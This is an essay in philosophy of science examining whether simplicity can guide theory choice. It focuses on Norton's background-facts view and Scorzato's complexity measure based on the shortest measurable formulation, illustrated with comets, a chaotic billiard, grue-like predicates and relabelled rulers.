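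Lewis hoped that for laws of nature the choice of standard wouldn't matter, because in our world one system would be best by every reasonable standard. This may well be true if the standards differ only in how they weigh simplicity against strength, but not if they differ over whether "green" or "grue" is the simpler predicate. Lewis therefore still needed natural properties to exclude vocabularies that treat predicates like "grue" as basic.

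### What scientists already know about the subject

Sober has long argued that a preference for simplicity is reasonable only given specific assumptions about the case at hand. For example, assumptions about boats and observers made it reasonable to think that Al and Beth had seen the same boat. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, quotes Sober's view that appealing to simplicity is "a surrogate for stating an empirical background theory", and argues that every good appeal to simplicity as a guide to truth is shorthand for the background facts that justify the conclusion.

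Norton holds that a simple description is a guide to truth only if its language suits the facts. When general relativity became famous in 1919, the astronomer George Ellery Hale admitted that its complications were beyond him. By 1973, a standard textbook described it as having the simplest geometric foundation of any physical theory. Mathematicians had meanwhile developed a language in which its laws were easy to state.

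We can use the same approach for the growing crystal, where one scientist fitted a straight line to lengths and another to areas. If the crystal's edges advance at a constant speed, length is the right quantity. If the surrounding liquid supplies new material at a constant rate and the crystal keeps the same thickness, the right quantity is area. The scientists can find out which is happening, so they don't need to decide which line is simpler.

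Norton's treatment of comets shows in more detail how background facts can replace simplicity. Gravitational theory implies that a body moving under the sun's attraction alone follows a curve of the form

*r* = *L*/(1 + *e* cos θ).

Here *r* is the distance from the sun, θ is the angle from the point of closest approach, *L* sets the width of the curve, and *e* is its *eccentricity*, which determines its shape. In 1861 James Watson described how astronomers fitted such curves to a newly discovered comet. They tried a parabola first, then an ellipse if the parabola failed, and then a hyperbola.

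| Orbit | Eccentricity | Numbers to adjust within the plane of the orbit | Order in which astronomers tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 | Not included |
| Parabola | 1 | 2 | First |
| Ellipse | Between 0 and 1 | 3 | Second |
| Hyperbola | More than 1 | 3 | Third |

Counting adjustable numbers would instead put the circle first, because a circle has only a width, while a parabola also has a direction. It would also leave the ellipse and the hyperbola tied. The astronomers started with the parabola because they knew that comets usually have very eccentric orbits and are visible only near the sun, where such orbits look almost the same. For example, if a parabola and an ellipse with an eccentricity of 0.99 both have an *L* of 2, their closest distances to the sun are 1 and about 1.005. Far from the sun they differ greatly, since the ellipse turns back at a distance of 200 and the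 parabola never does.

Norton suggests that astronomers tried the ellipse before the hyperbola for a physical reason too. A comet on an ellipse can't escape the sun, so it keeps coming back and we have many chances to see it, while a comet on a hyperbola passes only once.

Statistical rules also need background facts. In *Simplicity in Model Selection*, Norton (2021) argues that AIC's penalty comes from assumptions about how the data arise, including that the true hypothesis belongs to the family being tested, and not from a general principle of simplicity.

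On this view there is no general measure of simplicity, semantic or syntactic. But background facts support propositions rather than sentences, so equivalent formulations get the same support whatever their vocabulary. We choose the vocabulary using evidence about the subject. Emeralds, for instance, get their colour mainly from traces of chromium. Chemists know of no reason why the light that chromium absorbs should depend on the date, and this is a better reason to expect emeralds to be green in 2060 than the fact that "green" is a short word.

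But chemistry has grue-like hypotheses too. The hypothesis that chromium will absorb different light from 2050 on fits every measurement so far. If we reject it because it is more complicated, we are relying on simplicity again, and if we cite further facts about atoms, someone can construct a rival to those as well. Working chemists can reasonably ignore this, since they never have to defend all their knowledge at once. But Norton's approach takes many ordinary laws for granted, which is a problem for philosophers who hoped that simplicity would explain why we prefer such laws to grue-like ones.

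Scorzato thinks that purely local standards are dangerous for science. If each field has only its own standards, nobody has a general standard for criticising it from outside, and in the end "anything goes". He observes that when scientists dispute the value of a method, its supporters sometimes start a new discipline with its own experts and criteria. Without a general criterion, we would have to accept this as a perfectly good way to do science.

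Norton's view excuses a field less easily, because it makes inferences depend on facts, and a field can't make something a fact by agreeing on it. Outsiders can check, for example, whether most comets have eccentric orbits. Scorzato's point is stronger when the background facts are in dispute. General relativity and the rivals that match its data explain gravity differently, so their supporters can't settle the dispute by appealing to accepted facts about gravity. A purely local account needs some other shared knowledge to explain why physicists still prefer general relativity to most of these rivals.

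## Limiting the vocabulary to measurable quantities

Scorzato argues that physicists prefer general relativity to most of the rivals that match its data because the rivals take longer to state. For many of them, the only known formulation is Einstein's or Newton's theory with something added. Because this explanation relies on length, it needs a reason to exclude formulations such as Ξ = 0. Scorzato still measures simplicity by length, but admits only formulations tied to what scientists can measure, rather than limiting the vocabulary to natural kinds.

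### One measurement, one interval

A measurement can be imprecise, but it should give one range of neighbouring values. If a laboratory notebook gave a single temperature reading as "either 29.31 ± 0.01 °C or 32.05 ± 0.01 °C", we would assume that somebody had made a mistake.

Scorzato postulates that the result of a direct measurement of a quantity Q always has the form Q = Q₀ ± Δ, where Q₀ is the central value, Δ is the size of the error bar, and the values within the error bar form a single connected interval. In *Science and Illusions*, Scorzato (2016) adds that values must become less probable the further they are from Q₀. The postulate also covers yes-or-no properties. For example, a botanist who decides whether something is a tree records a 1 or a 0, and the error bar represents the chance of getting it wrong.

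The postulate is only a necessary condition for measurability, but it is enough to exclude Ξ. In the earlier example, the values 0.412, 0.007 and 0.350 became the single number 0.412007350. If each value may be off by 0.001, there are 27 combinations, which give nine separate groups of three neighbouring values of Ξ. The shortest interval that contains them all runs from 0.411006349 to 0.413008351. It contains 2,002,003 nine-digit numbers, including 0.412999999, for which the second and third values would both be 0.999. A scientist who reported Ξ with one connected error bar would therefore lose most of the information in the measurements.

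### The shortest measurable formulation

Scorzato describes a scientific theory as having four parts:

- P, the principles, which contain every assumption needed to derive the results, including the rules of logic and the models of the measuring instruments.
- R, the results that scientists have derived from the principles so far.
- B, the *basic measurable properties*, which appear in the principles and satisfy the postulate.
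- L, the language in which all of this is written.

The theory assumes that people can recognise a basic measurable property, but doesn't explain how. Euclid's geometry, for example, becomes a theory about real drawings once we assume that we can recognise a point and a straight line on paper. All other measurable properties must follow from the basic ones through the theory.

Two theories are *equivalent formulations* if some translation between them preserves their logical structure and theorems, and if every property measurable in one is measurable in the other, with the same precision and by the same experiments. "Ξ = 0" meets the first condition but not the second, so by this definition it isn't a formulation of the Standard Model.

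The complexity of a theory T is then the length of its principles in the shortest equivalent formulation:

C(T) = min length[P⁽ᴸ'ᴮ⁾],

where the minimum is over all available pairs of a language L and a set B of basic measurable properties.

The equations of electromagnetism illustrate the effect. In relativistic notation they shorten to □A = j and ∂·A = 0. But nobody can measure the potential A, so the principles must also define the electric and magnetic fields in terms of A, which adds back most of the length that the notation removed. Scorzato thinks the real advantage of the short equations is that they apply directly in every reference frame.

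Scorzato counts one theory as better than another if it is more accurate or has a lower C(T), and is no worse in the other respect. This avoids having to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity, but it leaves many pairs of theories unranked. For instance, a complete collection of experimental reports is extremely long but also extremely accurate, so a short theory that makes a few errors doesn't rank above it.

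### The mushroom billiard

C(T) would be useless if every theory had a very short measurable formulation. Scorzato argues that this is unlikely, mainly using the example of a small ball on a mushroom-shaped billiard table, which has a rounded cap on a rectangular stem. The ball doesn't spin, friction is negligible, and the walls are perfectly elastic. For some starting conditions the motion is chaotic, so balls that start very close together soon follow completely different paths.

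The ordinary formulation describes the ball by its position **q** and momentum **p**, which together make up its state *z*. The law is the Hamiltonian

H(**q**, **p**) = **p**²/2*m* + V(**q**),

where *m* is the ball's mass, and V is zero on the table and infinite outside it. The ball therefore moves in a straight line until it hits a wall. Scorzato counts about 35 characters for this, plus a few more for the shape of the table. The theory needs only one basic measurable property, which is whether the ball is at a certain reference position with a certain reference momentum. The same procedure works at all times, and the theory provides all other measurements of position and momentum.

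To shorten the law, let ξ be the ball's state at a starting time *t*₀. Because ξ describes the ball at that one time, it doesn't change as the ball moves, and we can write the whole law as "ξ = constant". To test the law, we have to connect ξ with something measurable, which we can do in two ways.

The first is to keep position and momentum as the measurable quantities. At *t*₀ they equal ξ, but at later times we need a formula that gives the present state in terms of ξ. The formula has to account for every bounce, so it gets longer as time passes. Replacing it with a short instruction to start from ξ and follow H until now would put H and the shape of the table back among the principles, which makes the new formulation longer than the old one.

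The second way is to treat ξ itself as measurable. If we could measure positions to the nearest millimetre at *t*₀, then a few bounces later we would have to determine ξ just as precisely from the ball's present state. Mechanics works equally well backwards in time, so two balls that are now in almost the same state may have started far apart. If we imagine moving the ball gradually across the table, its starting position jumps around, and the present positions that correspond to any given starting millimetre form many tiny, separate stretches.

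A simpler model of chaos lets us count these stretches. Let the state be two distances, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 1 metre. At every "bounce", the first decimal digit of *x* moves to the front of the decimals of *y*:

| Bounces | *x* | *y* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.738264 | 0.500912 |
| 1 | 0.38264 | 0.7500912 |
| 2 | 0.8264 | 0.37500912 |
| 3 | 0.264 | 0.837500912 |

After three bounces, the digits of the starting *y* begin at the fourth decimal place. So *y* started between 0.500 and 0.501 if its fourth, fifth and sixth decimals are now 5, 0 and 0. The values of *y* that meet this condition form 1,000 separate stretches, one in every millimetre, each a thousandth of a millimetre long. A ruler accurate to a millimetre can't show whether *y* is in one of them. With each further bounce, there are ten times as many stretches, each a tenth as long.

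We could start again with a new coordinate that records the state at a later time *t*₁, then another for *t*₂, and so on. But we couldn't work out the later coordinates from measurements of the first, so each would need its own basic measurable property. All three options fail to make the theory shorter:

| Law | Basic measurable properties | Length of the principles |
|---|---|---|
| H and the shape of the table | One reference state | About 35 characters, plus the shape |
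| ξ = constant | One reference state, linked to ξ by a formula | Grows with each bounce |
| ξ = constant | A new set of coordinates for each period | Grows with the number of periods |

A camera could make ξ easy to measure later by photographing the ball at *t*₀ and storing the picture. The stored value would have a good error bar, but we couldn't use it to work out where the ball is now. In the model, the first three decimals of the starting *x* and *y* give no information about *x* after three bounces. Using the camera therefore satisfies the postulate, but the resulting formulation isn't equivalent to the original, in which we can measure the present position to the nearest millimetre.

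Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, extends the argument to deep neural networks, which can have billions of adjustable parameters. A network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs has a very short description in terms of its final output: "cat" if the output is below 1/2 and "dog" otherwise. But changes to a picture that are too small for a human to see can move the output from almost certainly "cat" to almost certainly "dog". Scorzato concludes that the output isn't a measurable property of the picture, so the short description doesn't count. This conclusion depends on treating human vision as the measuring instrument, since a computer can easily calculate the output from the exact picture file. Scorzato accepts that some other short and measurable description might exist. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) cites the paper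 but still calls the lack of a universal definition of model complexity a significant challenge.

### Hiding the law instead of the measurement

There seems to be little published criticism of this proposal. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists eight works that cite the paper with the billiard. Three are by Scorzato, and judging by their titles and abstracts, none of the other five is a reply. The objections below are new here, except those Scorzato raises himself.

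The billiard shows that one natural way to shorten one theory fails. Scorzato admits that other ways may exist, but gives two reasons to expect similar problems elsewhere. First, most physical systems can behave chaotically, and a realistic theory combines assumptions from many fields, so chaos in one of them limits the vocabulary for all. Second, if the principles are too short to derive anything from, the measurable properties must already contain all the consequences, so these properties must be very numerous or very hard to interpret. He grants that an idealised solar system, whose orbits are regular, may avoid both problems. He concludes that we shouldn't assume a trivial formulation exists until someone finds one.

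But the billiard argument doesn't cover one candidate. Let M be a new predicate that applies to exactly the motions that H and the shape of the table allow. The theory can then be written as "M(*z*)", which has four characters. The state *z* still consists of position and momentum, so every measurement is the same as before. M isn't measurable, but Scorzato allows unmeasurable concepts in the principles, such as the wave functions of quarks.

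Scorzato can exclude this formulation with a requirement separate from his postulate about measurement. The principles must be sufficient for anyone to check whether a result follows from them. Nobody can do that with "M(*z*)" alone, so we have to add the definition of M, and the theory is no longer short.

Counting definitions toward a theory's complexity leads to the same difficulty as with Kolmogorov complexity, where a machine can have the definition built in. Scorzato counts the rules of mathematics and logic as principles, but reading those rules requires already understanding some notation, and someone could choose a notation in which M is as basic as squaring. Requiring quantities to be measurable doesn't exclude that notation, because the measurements are identical. Physicists share a notation in which squaring is basic and M isn't, but if the measure relies on that notation, it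 depends on the past use of symbols, much as Goodman's rule depends on the past use of predicates.

### Grue with an error bar

Scorzato grants that his proposal doesn't distinguish green from grue. Both are measurable, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" have equally short formulations. The proposal also doesn't settle which curve to fit, because rival variables may both be measurable, like the length and area of the growing crystal.

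The same problem arises for numerical laws. At constant volume, the pressure of a gas is proportional to its temperature, P = *c*T. Let T* be the temperature in kelvins until 2050, and the square of the temperature divided by 300 after that. A reading of 400 ± 1 K in 2060 gives a T* of about 533 ± 3, a single connected interval. The law P = *c*T* fits all the readings so far and is as short as the original if T* counts as one symbol, but it predicts different pressures after 2050.

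Scorzato replies that such examples are too small to be realistic, because they have very few consequences. *Science and Illusions* describes a fuller theory that also contains a date. The fictional Professor Furbetto replaces the gravitational constant G in Einstein's theory with a function of time, G(t), which makes no detectable difference until the last day of 2017 and has dramatic effects after that. Furbetto also uses G(t) and some extra assumptions to "predict" three lottery numbers correctly. Scorzato compares this with Einstein's theory plus the bare assumption that those three numbers would come up. The two fit the evidence equally well until the end of 2017, but Furbetto's is longer. To make it as short, Furbetto would have to connect G(t) more directly with something measurable, which Scorzato argues is impossible.

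The gas law suggests why a larger theory helps. Temperature also appears in the laws of melting, radiation and chemical reactions. A rival theory that uses T* for gases and T for everything else has to relate T* to T, and that relation must mention a date. Ordinary physics needs only T. Since C(T) takes the shortest formulation in either vocabulary, people who grew up with T* will also find ordinary physics simpler. So for this pair of theories, the measure satisfies both the translation and discrimination conditions. This result depends on the laws sharing quantities and doesn't involve chaos.

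However, we can attach the date to the thermometer instead. Suppose a rival theory agrees with ordinary physics, except that from 2050 on every thermometer will display ten degrees more than the true temperature. Let the "display*" be the number on the display until 2050, and that number minus ten afterwards. The rival principle is then that the display* equals the temperature, which is as short as the ordinary principle that the display equals the temperature. Anyone with a calendar can read the display*, and its error bar is connected. If a theory also describes the light from the display, we can attach the date to whichever reading comes last, and there is always a last one because every theory has to treat some properties as basic.

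Scorzato can't easily object that "display*" is the wrong way to read a thermometer, because he accepts that nothing in a theory can fix how people interpret its basic measurable properties. He intends the postulate only to exclude some implausible interpretations. A large theory therefore makes it harder to hide a date in its laws, but not in its basic readings.

### Which values are neighbours

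An interval is connected only relative to an ordering of the values, and a different vocabulary may order them differently. Take a ruler with marks from 0 to 9, and suppose that someone relabels them as follows:

| Old label | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label | 0 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 9 | 6 | 3 |

A reading of 4 ± 1 on the old labels covers the marks 3, 4 and 5. On the new labels, these are 1, 8 and 5, which aren't consecutive. Conversely, 5 ± 1 on the new labels covers the old marks 2, 5 and 8. Each system breaks up the other's intervals, a symmetry like the one between green and grue.

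Scorzato considers requiring a new quantity to vary continuously with one that we can already measure, but rejects this because we would then need to explain what makes the old quantity measurable. The postulate avoids mentioning a second quantity, but it still needs a way to decide which values are neighbours. The best answer probably comes from the instruments. Someone who glances at a ruler may confuse the marks 3, 4 and 5, but not 2, 5 and 8, whatever labels they have. We can therefore require values that an instrument tends to confuse to lie next to each other. Which values get confused depends on the instrument and not on our vocabulary, so this requirement excludes the new labels.

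The repaired rule still allows any change that keeps neighbouring values next to each other, such as replacing T by T* or lengths by areas. It is weakest for properties with only two values, because two values are always neighbours, so it does not rule out swapping green and blue.

### Available languages

The definition of C(T) takes a minimum over *available* formulations. Scorzato accepts that the result depends on which languages we can think of, and regards this as a limit of our knowledge rather than a bias. Finding a shorter formulation counts as progress. But then C(T) can fall while the theory's claims stay the same, so it partly measures our ingenuity. It can also fall when someone invents an instrument, because a previously unmeasurable quantity may become a basic measurable property.

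The 2024 definition instead refers to all possible formulations in any language. This makes C(T) independent of which formulations we have thought of, but we can know only an upper limit on it. Suppose the shortest known formulations of two theories have 100 and 120 characters, and the shortest possible ones have 90 and 60. The second theory is then simpler by this definition, even though its shortest known formulation is longer.

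Scorzato answers that we should suspend judgement when two theories have similar lengths, and that many cases are clear anyway. If the only known way to state one theory is to state another and add a list of exceptions, it would take a remarkable discovery to show that the first is shorter. We also don't need to count every character, because rival theories usually share most of their assumptions. For example, Scorzato compares special relativity with the older mechanics of Galileo and Newton, which differs from it in one principle. In the older theory, intervals of time and space are the same in all inertial frames (frames of reference that aren't accelerating), while in special relativity the speed of light is the same in all of them. The two principles are about equally long, but the older theory would need many additional assumptions to match the evidence.

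This is a sensible way to compare theories that differ by a few additions. It is less helpful when a new theory introduces its own concepts, since its supporters may not yet have found the best way to write it. Scorzato thinks general relativity was in this situation in 1919, when its mathematics was still unfamiliar in physics and a patched version of Newton's theory wasn't clearly more complex.

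### Whether the measure is syntactic or semantic

Scorzato calls his notion of simplicity syntactic, and C(T) does count symbols. But he insists that simplicity can't depend on syntax alone, because it also depends on how a theory is connected with experience. He remarks that any definition becomes syntactic "in some sense" once it is precise. That would make the label rather uninformative, so it is more useful to ask what can change the value of C(T).

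Rewriting a theory in another measurable vocabulary doesn't change C(T), because C(T) is the minimum over all such vocabularies. In this respect it improves on the length of the shortest sentence in one chosen language. The equivalence condition needs more care, because Lewis's "Everything is F" isn't an equivalent formulation in Scorzato's sense if nobody can measure F. The repair, as for word counts, is to assign every sentence the length of the shortest measurable formulation of its proposition.

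The resulting measure gives the same value to all logically equivalent sentences, but that value depends on what people can measure as well as on the proposition. Unless we include all possible languages, it also depends on which languages people have thought of. Two civilisations with different instruments could therefore assign different values to the same proposition without either making a mistake. They would get the same value if they shared their instruments and languages and agreed on which mathematical symbols the reader may take for granted.
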